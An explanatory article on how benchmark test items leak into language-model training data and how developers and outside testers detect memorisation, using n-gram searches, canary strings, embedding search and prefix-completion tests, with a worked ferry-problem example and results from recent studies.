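# Testing whether an AI model has memorised benchmark questions, and what a clean result shows

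## What it means to memorise a benchmark item

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks, each with a reference answer, that developers and researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. MMLU consists of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the unrepaired code, writes a change, and passes if the project's tests then succeed. An item is a single question or task together with its reference answer. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) writes an item as a pair (q, a), where q is everything the model receives before it must answer, including instructions and answer options, and a is the correct continuation. A web page may contain only the question or only the answer.

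A model's score on 500 bugs that programmers fixed years ago is useful as evidence of how well it will fix new ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats a benchmark score as support for an inference about a capability or safety property. It counts contamination, the presence of test items or close equivalents in the training data, among the things that weaken that inference. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes companies using outside test results to judge whether a model is safe to deploy. OpenAI tracks coding ability as part of its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for managing severe risks, and in February 2026 it stopped reporting one version of SWE-bench partly because models had seen the answers. Memorising a set of hacking exercises makes a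 model look more dangerous than it is, while memorising a set of safety questions makes it look safer.

### How test items get into a model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers run text through the network in batches, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and involves billions or trillions of examples. The procedure doesn't separate learning a skill from learning a passage, so the adjustment that makes the model a little better at arithmetic problems in general also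 makes it a little better at the particular problem in the training text.

Post-training follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring attempts. An automatic checker often scores the attempts at mathematics and code. Post-training data looks a lot like a benchmark because it also consists of questions with checkable answers. During reinforcement learning, the model can even learn an item's answer without ever receiving it as text, because the reward alone can steer the model towards it.

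Braun lists four routes by which an item can reach the training data: a direct copy, a paraphrase, the source document the item came from, and later discussion of the benchmark. SWE-bench is exposed to all four. As OpenAI explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), its problems come from public code repositories that many developers train on, and people widely discuss both the repositories and the benchmark. The repositories contain the repaired code and release notes describing the repairs, so a developer who deleted every copy of the benchmark file would still be training on the solutions.

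Post-training can expose a model to benchmark questions more directly. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers release their data as well as their weights. They found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had run standard filters to keep benchmark questions out and had reported ZebraLogic scores, but has since fixed the error. Even a few copies of a benchmark in the training data can raise scores. In an experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small model fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for the same model fine-tuned on 15,000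 clean examples. On two of the six, it beat a version fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples.

### Three questions about one item

*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that researchers have no unified definition of "contamination". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word whenever a model has trained on the questions used to evaluate it. *FictionalQA* (2025) also requires that the leaked test material inflate the model's performance. A model that trained on a question it could have solved anyway is therefore contaminated under the report's definition but not under *FictionalQA*'s.

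It helps to distinguish exposure, memorisation and score effect. Exposure means that the item was in the training data. Memorisation means that the model's weights now hold information specific to that item. The score effect is any change in the score caused by the exposure.

Take an invented item: "The ferry *Maren* leaves Port Ellery at 9:40 and crosses a 27-kilometre strait at 18 kilometres an hour. When does it arrive?" The crossing takes an hour and a half, so the reference answer is 11:10. Suppose a teacher copied the item onto a website, forty other sites copied it from there, and a large model trained on all of these pages, so exposure is certain. Given only the words "The ferry *Maren* leaves Port Ellery", the model continues with the right time, distance and speed. It could hardly have guessed these, so it has also memorised the item. But the model gets every new ferry problem right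 too, and it would still answer 11:10 if it had never trained on those pages, so the score effect is zero.

A weaker model, which solves such problems three times in ten, is trained on the same forty pages. It cannot recite the question and has retained only a link between *Maren*, Port Ellery and 11:10, but that link is enough for it to answer correctly every time. A tester who asks it to recite the question will find no sign of memorisation, even though training has raised its accuracy on this item from 30% to 100%.

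Written out, the score effect on an item is

P(correct answer | item in training) − P(correct answer | item left out),

with everything else about the training held the same. The second term belongs to a model that normally does not exist, and this is why the score effect is so much harder to establish than exposure. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, got round the difficulty by training models in pairs on newly written tasks, so that each task was in the data of one model and missing from the data of its partner. Exposure raised accuracy by between 3.2 and 10.7 points, depending on the model and the kind of task, and the gain survived when Singh reworded the tasks. Singh also points out that reciting an item word for word does not settle why the model answered it correctly. The large model in the ferry example recites perfectly and owes its score to arithmetic.

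### Memorising and exploiting

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, introduced the distinction between storing an item, which they called memorisation, and benefiting from it, which they called exploitation, and they measured both. They used BERT, a small model of an earlier generation that learns by filling in masked words, and tested it mainly on SST-5, a set of sentences from film reviews, each with one of five labels for how positive it is. They split the test sentences randomly into two halves, mixed one half and its correct labels into Wikipedia text, kept the other half out, and pre-trained BERT on the mixture.

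The researchers measured memorisation by masking the label after each sentence and checking whether the pre-trained model gave the correct label the highest probability. They then subtracted the model's accuracy on the unseen half from its accuracy on the seen half. To measure exploitation, they first fine-tuned the model to classify reviews in the ordinary way, then took the same difference in classification accuracy. They had assigned sentences to the two halves at random, so a gap in accuracy cannot come from one half being systematically easier.

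With 200 copies of the contaminated data, memorisation reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies diluted in ten times as much Wikipedia text, memorisation was still 15 points but exploitation was below one, so the model had stored some of the labels and made practically no use of them. Timing also mattered. When the contaminated text came in the last third of pre-training, memorisation stayed fairly high and exploitation disappeared. When it came in the first third, exploitation reached as much as 17 points and exceeded the measured memorisation.

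The last case is a problem for anyone who hopes to clear a model by testing its recall. A model cannot exploit labels it has kept no trace of, so the masked-label test must have missed some of what the model retained. Magar and Schwartz therefore treat their measure as a lower bound. Their numbers should not be applied to current systems, which are vastly larger, learn by a different objective and mostly answer benchmark questions without fine-tuning on the task. But the experiment does show that measured recall and the effect on the score can differ in either direction, so a recall test that finds nothing does not rule out an inflated score.

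### Degrees of recall

One definition quoted in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* counts a string as memorised if a prompt shorter than the string makes the model reproduce it. This is easy to check and catches the most obvious cases, but it misses many others.

A model that has memorised less than an item's verbatim text may remember only the answer, as the weaker ferry model did. One that has memorised less still may remember only the idea of a solution, or one useful fragment of it. In an example from OpenAI, the hidden tests for a SWE-bench item on the Django web framework required a parameter named `edit_only` that the problem statement did not explicitly ask for. While working on the item, GPT-5.2 noted in its written reasoning that such a parameter had perhaps been added around Django 4.1. This gave it an advantage over a programmer who had never read Django's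 release notes, even if it did not remember the gold patch (the original human-written code change that serves as the reference answer).

The lowest level is familiarity with a style of question, which "memorise" no longer describes well. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of ZebraLogic and tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the puzzles it had trained on and by 6.5 points on the others, so more than half of the gain came from practice with this sort of puzzle and about 5 points were specific to the items. On MuSR, another reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by around 20 points on both halves, so training on the specific items gave no extra benefit. Some of the gain on unseen items may be real improvement, since the training examples included worked reasoning from a stronger model. Either way, a test that looks for traces of individual items cannot detect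 this kind of gain, and a score can become a less accurate measure of general ability even when the model has memorised nothing.

### What a tester can see

Which of these traces a tester can look for depends on access.

| Access | What the tester has | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text output | The model's replies to prompts | Asking for items from memory; comparing scores on old and new questions |
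| Token probabilities | How likely the model rates each token of a text | Checking whether test items look unusually probable to the model |
| Weights and activations | The network's numbers, and the values it computes while processing a text | Training classifiers on the model's internal state; experiments with further training |
| Training data | The text itself | Searching for the items |

Evaluators usually call access to text output black-box access and full access to the internals white-box access, with grey-box access in between. Definitions differ on whether white-box access includes the training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the data in white-box access, which the model's owner typically has. Charnock and colleagues treat the data as a separate kind of information, which suits this subject better because many developers publish a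 model's weights but not its training data. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and read every activation in it. Only a few projects, including Olmo 3, make everything in the table's four rows public.

For closed frontier models, the leading systems that companies offer only as a service, the developer has every kind of access in the table, while outsiders have little more than the first row. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Querying the training data is the most direct test for exposure, but the scheme proposed by Charnock and colleagues allows controlled queries only in the most generous of its three tiers of disclosure. This is therefore the test that outsiders are least likely to be able to run.

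Token probabilities are a partial exception, but they are becoming less available. Anthropic has never provided them, according to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, and its own documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, lists the setting that requests them as ignored. Google offered them for earlier Gemini models, but a reply in a thread on its developer forum, J_Kvt's *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, confirms that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended. OpenAI's position is less clear. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers report getting some probabilities from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, while a standard error message states that reasoning models don't support the feature. Even where such a feature works, it may not return the probabilities a contamination test needs. The test usually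 needs the probability of a benchmark item that the tester supplies, but the feature that Dong (2025) presents in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* covers only the token the model chose and its top alternatives.

### Making "not memorised" testable

Taken literally, "the model did not memorise this item" means that nothing in the model's weights depends on having been trained on the item, which no set of prompts could show. A testable version of the claim has to specify which trace was looked for (the wording, the answer or a step of the solution) and how, including the level of access to the model. It also needs a control set of comparable items that were certainly not in the training data, because some test questions are so formulaic that a model can complete them by guessing. Finally, it needs to state the procedure's power, which is how often it detects memorisation of a given strength when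 that memorisation is present.

For the ferry problem, such a claim might be that the model, given the first seven words, produces the correct distance and speed no more often than it does for 200 ferry problems written after its training data ended. The claim would add that in a similar model deliberately trained on ten copies of such problems, the procedure detects them nine times in ten. This is a modest claim about the wording of the question. Extending it to the answer is harder, because a competent model will produce 11:10 whether or not the *Maren* problem was in its training data.

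## Searching the training data for test items

Anyone who holds a model's training data can test for exposure directly by searching the data for benchmark questions. Developers mostly do this before training so they can delete any copies, a step called decontamination. They can also search after training to find out which items were in the data. Either way, they must first decide what counts as a copy, because web pages rarely reproduce a question character for character. Websites strip out symbols, people retype questions from memory, and page layouts break lines in odd places.

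### Matching runs of words

The usual method is n-gram overlap. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and two texts that share long runs probably have a common origin. The search takes four steps:

1. Normalise both texts, for instance by putting everything in lower case and replacing punctuation with spaces.
2. Cut the test item into every possible run of n words. An item of L words gives L − n + 1 runs.
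3. Look the runs up in the training data. In practice a program stores all of the benchmark's runs in a table, then passes once through the training data and checks each run there against the table.
4. Work out what share of the item's runs a training document contains, and flag the document if the share is above a threshold.

The ferry question reads, "The ferry *Maren* leaves Port Ellery at 9:40 and crosses a 27-kilometre strait at 18 kilometres an hour. When does it arrive?" After normalising, it has 24 words. With n = 8, it gives 17 runs, beginning with "the ferry maren leaves port ellery at 9" and "ferry maren leaves port ellery at 9 40". Suppose a homework site reprints the question but shortens "18 kilometres an hour" to "18 km an hour". The seven runs containing "kilometres" no longer match. The other ten, 59% of the total, still do, so a threshold of 40% catches the page.

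A second site might reword the question: "Departing from Port Ellery at twenty to ten, the *Maren* has 27 km of open water ahead of it and makes 18 km/h. What time does it dock?" The answer is still 11:10, and a model trained on this page could learn it just as well. But the longest run of words the two versions share is "port ellery at", so a search for runs of four or more words would find no match.

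| n | Runs in the item | Runs left after one changed word | Runs shared with the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 | 19 (86%) | 1 (5%) |
| 8 | 17 | 10 (59%) | 0 |
| 13 | 12 | 5 (42%) | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering n to three doesn't solve the problem. The item's three-word runs include "kilometres an hour" and "when does it", which occur in many documents unrelated to the *Maren*. Raising n removes these accidental matches, but at n = 20 a single altered word makes the search miss the question.

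The tester must also choose whether the threshold applies to the share of the item's runs that appear in the document or the share of the document's runs that come from the item. If a 5,000-word page of puzzles reprints the ferry question exactly, the page contains 100% of the item's runs, but those runs make up only about 0.3% of the page. A rule based on the document's share would not flag the page.

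### GPT-3 and the choice of n

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tried to remove test items from the training data by searching for runs of 13 words that also appeared in a benchmark. They cut out each run along with 200 characters on either side, and discarded any document that these cuts split into more than ten pieces. A bug let some overlaps through, and by the time they noticed, retraining the model would have cost too much.

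They therefore ran a second search to estimate how contamination had affected the scores, this time setting n separately for each benchmark. A ten-word question contains no run of 13 words, so a search with n = 13 cannot find it, however many copies the training data contains. They based n on the length of the benchmark's shorter examples, with a maximum of 13. For ordinary text they also set a minimum of eight, because shorter runs produced too many accidental matches. They then compared the model's score on each full benchmark with its score on the items that had no match, and for most benchmarks the difference was negligible.

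Their search also produced many matches that meant little. It flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks, where each item is a passage with questions about it. In every match they inspected by hand, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers.

### What developers disclose

Developers describe their current practice mainly in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to report how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gives an unusually detailed account of decontamination, describing three filters that each target a different kind of copy.

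For multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU, the company searched for exact copies of question-and-answer pairs and removed documents that contained five or more. This limit presumably spares pages that match by accident, but it also spares a page that reprints four questions with their answers. For longer items, the company compared runs of 20 tokens (20-grams) and removed any document with more than 40% overlap with an evaluation. It is unclear from the card whether the 40% refers to the item's runs or the document's. One changed token matters less here than in the ferry example, since it affects at most 20 of the 481 runs in a 500-token item. The remaining filter removed documents that contained a canary string, a marker explained below.

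Staff then searched the filtered data by hand for descriptions, questions and answers from the benchmarks. They confirmed low contamination for many of them, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The filters had failed for the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and the first hint of this was in the model's working. One question asks for the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 is non-empty and has a least common multiple of 2025. The answer is the sum of the fraction's numerator and denominator in lowest terms. The model correctly counted 27,904 suitable subsets out of 32,768, then wrongly subtracted one for the empty set, which the count had already excluded. Its last line adds 27,903 to 32,768, which makes 60,671, but gives the result as 237, the correct answer.

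Anthropic takes the jump as a sign of memorisation. Its staff investigated and found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers still in the training data. Some had escaped removal because of differences in formatting. A correction to the same card shows that a developer can also be wrong about its own data. In the first version, the company stated that it had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, but it had trained on a reshuffled mixture that also included the public test set. The score it reported came from a different, semi-private set that it had not trained on.

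Text filters miss test items that consist partly of pictures. Anthropic kept its earlier method and added perceptual hashing, according to its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). A perceptual hash is a short code based on an image's broad appearance. One simple version shrinks the picture to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares and writes a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one. A resized or recompressed copy gets the same or nearly the same 64 digits, even though an ordinary file comparison would treat it as a different image. Anthropic drops any training example with an image whose hash matches one from a benchmark. Cropping or redrawing a picture can still change its hash, and the method doesn't check the accompanying text. Even after filtering, Anthropic found that the training data contained most of the question-and-answer pairs from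 CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, and many images from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions.

Later disclosures are less detailed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has no section on decontamination and describes data cleaning only in general terms, as methods "including deduplication and classification". It reports a score of 91% on 49 mathematics problems drawn from research abstracts posted in June 2026, the month of the model's knowledge cutoff. Although Anthropic has complete access to the training data, it had not checked whether those abstracts were included, and it states that it can't rule out some contamination.

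OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* puts the model's text data at more than 10 trillion tokens and describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". That description doesn't show whether OpenAI searched the text for benchmark items, or how thoroughly. To judge how clean a particular score is, an outsider needs the matching rule, the threshold, the stages of training that the developer searched, and the number of matches for that benchmark. Of these, the card for Opus 4.5 gives the rules and thresholds but no count for each benchmark.

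### Canary strings

Benchmark authors can make a developer's search easier by marking their files with a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. The string usually sits next to a request not to train on the document. Two widely used canary strings come from BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark, and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation. A developer can search for one exact string instead of comparing trillions of tokens with every test question, and the search still works if the questions are reworded, as long as the string stays in the document.

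A canary string, a line of random characters at the top of a benchmark file, often gets separated from the questions. Someone who pastes a single question into a forum has no reason to include it, and a screenshot, translation or blog post explaining the answer will usually omit it too. The bug reports and fixes behind SWE-bench never had a canary on the projects' own sites. Canaries also help keep test items out of training data only if developers filter for them. Anthropic removed marked documents, and sometimes whole collections of associated documents, when preparing the data for Opus 4.5. It also asks people who run public benchmarks to put canaries on the answers that models produce, because published model answers were among the AIME material that its filtering missed.

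A canary can also serve as evidence after training. Nobody could guess the string, so a model that can complete it must have had it in its training data, though the model may not have memorised any of the questions beside it. A model that can't complete the string may still have trained on unmarked copies of the questions, or on marked copies that left no retrievable trace.

### Rewritten items

Paraphrasing a test item, as in the ferry example, is easy. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured how much training on paraphrased items could raise a model's scores. They reworded items from MMLU, from a set of school mathematics problems and from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The reworded items got past n-gram filters. After training on them, a model with 13 billion weights, small even then,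 scored about as well on those benchmarks as GPT-4, the strongest model of the time.

To find such items, they replaced word matching with a two-stage search. First, an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The search uses these lists to pick out the training texts closest to each test item. A language model then judges whether each pair is the same problem. With this method, they found that 8–18% of HumanEval overlapped with widely used public training sets.

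Spiesberger and colleagues applied much the same method to a larger body of data in February 2026, using the open training data of Olmo 3. They call a training text a semantic duplicate if it has the same content as a test item in different words. They measured closeness by cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a and b are the two lists of numbers. The value is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. Embedding the whole of a training set is expensive, so they took a 1% sample of the pre-training data, chosen to keep the proportions of its sources, together with all of the post-training data. For each benchmark problem they had a Gemini model judge the 100 closest training texts.

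Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in the version of MBPP they tested, a set of 257 beginners' Python exercises. They also found duplicates for 77.5% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of 468 competition programming problems. That figure fell to 28.4% when they checked only the closest text for each problem. Because the result depends heavily on how many of the closest texts are checked, they regard their results as lower bounds.

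The 100% for MBPP is probably due more to how common beginners' exercises are than to leaks. Thousands of tutorials ask the reader to reverse a string or find the largest number in a list, and their writers could have set these exercises without knowing of the benchmark. The Gemini judge could also count a text as a type of duplicate if it contained only part of a problem, or a larger problem that included it. The origin of the duplicates doesn't matter for predicting a model's score, though, if training on them has the same effect as training on the test.

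### What training on duplicates does

Spiesberger and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on half of each of three benchmarks (MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP), using rewritten items as well as exact copies. For MuSR, whose items are murder mysteries generated from a diagram of clues, they kept the essential clues and had a model write a new story around them. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues or swapped categories, such as colours for shapes. For MBPP, they reworded the tasks and wrote different programs to solve them. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for the half used in training, then the half left out. Ranges cover several ways of rewriting.

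| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After exact copies | After rewritten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |

Training on rewritten MuSR stories raised the model's MuSR accuracy as much as training on the originals, and the gain was equally large on mysteries the model had never trained on. Accuracy on TrueDetective, a different set of detective puzzles, hardly changed. The model had apparently improved at MuSR but not at detective reasoning in general, which the paper calls shallow generalisation. Training on texts that were close to MuSR in the embedding but were not duplicates changed its MuSR score by at most about three points.

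The other two benchmarks don't fit this pattern neatly. Training on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and training on the most heavily altered ones lowered the score by more than eight points. Training on rewritten MBPP exercises raised accuracy on both halves of MBPP, but it also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. That looks more like the effect of programming practice than familiarity with one test. The MBPP results are also noisy, since the untrained model's scores on the two halves differed by about six points.

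These experiments used only benchmark material, which no developer would do. For a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues first estimated how many duplicates training data naturally contains. Among the 0.1% of training texts closest to an MBPP problem, about 40% were duplicates, or roughly 4 duplicates of each problem per 10,000 training texts. They then took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with rewritten versions of 125 MuSR items, four for each item. A model fine-tuned on clean examples scored 50.0% on MuSR. The contaminated model scored 66.4% on the items whose duplicates it had trained on and 54.4% on the rest. These figures come from the paper's table and imply gains of 16.4 and 4.4 points, but the paper's text gives 12 and 5.6. A second model, Qwen3, gained 12 points on the duplicated items and scored slightly lower than the clean model on the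 others. The results are good evidence of a gain on duplicated items, but weak evidence that a small number of duplicates also helps on other items from the same benchmark.

Whether 4 in 10,000 is a realistic rate of duplicates depends on the benchmark. The figure comes from beginners' programming exercises, which are very common online, but the experiment applies it to murder mysteries, for which the search of Olmo 3's data found no duplicates. Fine-tuning also puts the duplicates at the end of training, and Magar and Schwartz found with BERT that the effect of exposure on the score depends on when it happens.

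### What an empty search rules out

If a developer searches all the data from every stage of training and finds no run of 13 words from a benchmark, the data contains no verbatim copy of any item of 13 words or more. This is the only result in this subject that comes from examining the data itself. It holds only for the data the developer searched. Olmo 3's developers had filters, but half of ZebraLogic still reached the model through the reinforcement learning data.

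Searching only a sample rules out much less. If a corpus holds k randomly scattered copies of an item and the tester searches 1% of the corpus, the chance of missing every copy is 0.99^k. For the ferry question's forty copies, that chance is 67%, so the sample will probably be clean even though the corpus contains the item. It takes about 300 copies to reduce the chance to 5%. The finding that Olmo 3's data contains no duplicates of MuSR is therefore firm for the post-training data, which the researchers embedded in full, but much weaker for the pre-training data.

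An n-gram search can find nothing even when the training data contains paraphrases, translations or explanations of the answer. This problem is probably growing, because developers increasingly use models to rewrite existing text into more training data, and rewriting a benchmark question produces the kind of duplicate that word matching misses. Anthropic and OpenAI both list synthetic data among the material for their recent models. Developers can reduce the risk by filtering both before and after the rewriting. An embedding search finds some of the duplicates that word matching misses, but its result depends on how many candidates it examines and how well the judge recognises a duplicate.

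A match shows at most that the model was exposed to the material. It may be a passage without its questions, as in GPT-3's reading-comprehension benchmarks, or a question without its answer. The effect of even a full duplicate on the score varies. Rewritten items in the training data added about 20 points on MuSR but at most two on ZebraLogic. Olmo 3's score on ZebraLogic rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the reinforcement learning that included the leaked puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues think the leak probably caused the rise, but the same training also gave the model general practice in reasoning, and no version of the model was trained the same way without the puzzles.

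Comparing scores on matched and unmatched items, as Brown and colleagues did for GPT-3, comes closer to estimating the effect of the copies on the score. But the two groups can differ in other ways. People copy famous questions more often than obscure ones, and famous questions may be easier, so the matched items could score higher even if the model had learned nothing from the copies. If the items people discuss most online are the hard ones, the bias can run the other way and hide a real effect.

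## Asking the model to complete test questions from memory

An outsider who cannot search a model's training data can look for traces of it in what the model writes. The most common way is to give the model the beginning of a benchmark question and see whether it produces the rest. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) describe an early version of this test in *Time Travel in LLMs*. They tried two prompts for each item. One named the dataset and the portion of it the item came from, and the other only asked for a completion. In one of their examples, GPT-4 reproduced the text exactly when the prompt named the dataset, but not when the prompt left the name out.

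Most later studies use a simpler procedure, partial-prompt completion. The tester cuts each question after 40, 60 or 80% of its words, gives the model the first part as raw text, and compares the model's continuation with the rest of the question. The model usually uses greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step, so the result doesn't depend on chance. The table shows the three cuts for the ferry question, which has 22 words, counting by spaces.

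| Prefix | Last words the model receives | Words it must supply |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | "Port Ellery at 9:40" | "and crosses a 27-kilometre strait at 18 kilometres an hour. When does it arrive?" |
| 60% | "a 27-kilometre strait" | "at 18 kilometres an hour. When does it arrive?" |
| 80% | "at 18 kilometres an" | "hour. When does it arrive?" |

A model that had never seen the question would have to guess both the distance and the speed if it were given the first 40% of the text, but with the first 80% it would only have to finish a unit of measurement and add the obvious question.

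Testers score the continuation in two ways. Exact match counts an item as recalled only if the continuation reproduces the whole remainder, usually ignoring small differences in formatting. ROUGE-L gives partial credit. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If the tester trims the continuation to the length of the true remainder, m words, then

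ROUGE-L = (length of the LCS) / m.

Suppose the model is given 60% of the ferry question and writes "at 20 kilometres an hour. When does it arrive?" Eight of the nine words match, so the score is 0.89. A common threshold for calling an item memorised is 0.75, so this item would count as memorised even though the model got the number wrong, and the number was the only word it could not have guessed.

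### Evidence that models recite test questions

The best-known result from this test concerns Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5's scores on mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random, but did little for Meta's Llama models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen2.5 had trained on the benchmarks and that the random rewards only helped it recall memorised answers. They ran the completion test on several problem sets, including MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems.

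For one of these problems, Qwen2.5-7B received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It continued with "it true that 2^24 is a perfect nth power?" and then worked out the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, continued with a different question, about divisors. Nothing in the prefix points to the number 2^24, so Qwen's continuation is unlikely to be a lucky guess.

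The table shows the percentage of problems each model completed exactly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics. The AMC is another American school competition.

| Problem set (number of problems) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 40% prefix | 60% | 80% | Llama 3.1 8B, 40% prefix | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 39.2 | 54.6 | 65.8 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 17.8 |
| AMC (83) | 36.1 | 42.2 | 55.4 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |
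| AIME 2024 (30) | 16.7 | 20.0 | 56.7 | 0 | 0 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 (100) | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of the problems in MATH-500 and none in the two newest sets. Mathematical skill doesn't explain this, because even a strong mathematician could not supply the missing numbers in a problem they had never seen.

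Wu and colleagues also checked whether the model's continuation of a partial question contained the right answer. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama 2.4%. On the AMC problems, Qwen scored 53.0% with the full question, 53.0% with the last fifth missing, and 43.4% with 60% of the text missing. The last fifth may often add nothing essential, as in the ferry question, but that is less likely to explain the result with 60% missing. For the AMC problems, at least, the score is weak evidence of how well the model solves new ones.

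To test their explanation of the random rewards, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these problems, training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while training with random rewards brought no reliable gain. This fits their explanation, but the comparison isn't clean. Long sums differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new, and the researchers also had to switch from right-or-wrong rewards to graded ones.

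Newer models also recite well-known text. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first 40% of each of 30 popular riddles. The best model reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The researchers also wrote an altered version of each riddle with the trick removed. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the more often it got the altered version wrong. General ability should help with both versions, so the opposite effects suggest that the models were retrieving the original answers.

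### Completing questions the model has never seen

Wu and colleagues' table also gives a reason to interpret exact completions cautiously. Given the first 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed five of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a contest held after Alibaba had released the model. Llama completed three.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ran the test on more models and described it as "high-precision", meaning that the items it flags usually do overlap with the training data. As a control they used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Qwen models had no consistent advantage there, which supports the view that they complete old mathematics problems from memory rather than through a general ability to finish questions. But when given the first 80% of each SimpleQA question, the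 Llama model completed 19.9% of them exactly and Qwen2.5-32B completed 23.1%. If the models had not seen SimpleQA, as Tu and colleagues assume, then a model can guess the ending of about one in five of these questions.

*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often such guesses produce false positives. The audit covers seven small open-weight models from four families: two Qwen2.5 models, two Qwen3 models, one Olmo 3 model, and two R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math. Anand tested them on MATH-500 and, as a control, on the 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. The 2026 contest took place after all seven models were released. The 2025 contest is a less certain control, because Qwen3 and Olmo 3 could have trained on it and because similar versions of several problems were online beforehand.

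At a 60% prefix, the ROUGE-L threshold of 0.75 flagged 22.6% of MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 8.0% for Olmo 3. How often it flagged a problem depended heavily on how many words were left to complete:

| Words left | Problems | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 178 | 31.5% | 15.7% | 11.8% |
| 9–14 | 162 | 22.8% | 9.9% | 9.3% |
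| 15–24 | 105 | 16.2% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| 25 or more | 55 | 5.5% | 0% | 0% |

Remainders of eight words or fewer produced between 49% and 73% of all flags, depending on the model. MATH-500 problems are short, so a 60% cut leaves eight words or fewer in 36% of them, and an 80% cut does so in 73%. On MinervaMath, an older set whose remainders are about twice as long, the same threshold flagged at most 3.3% of problems.

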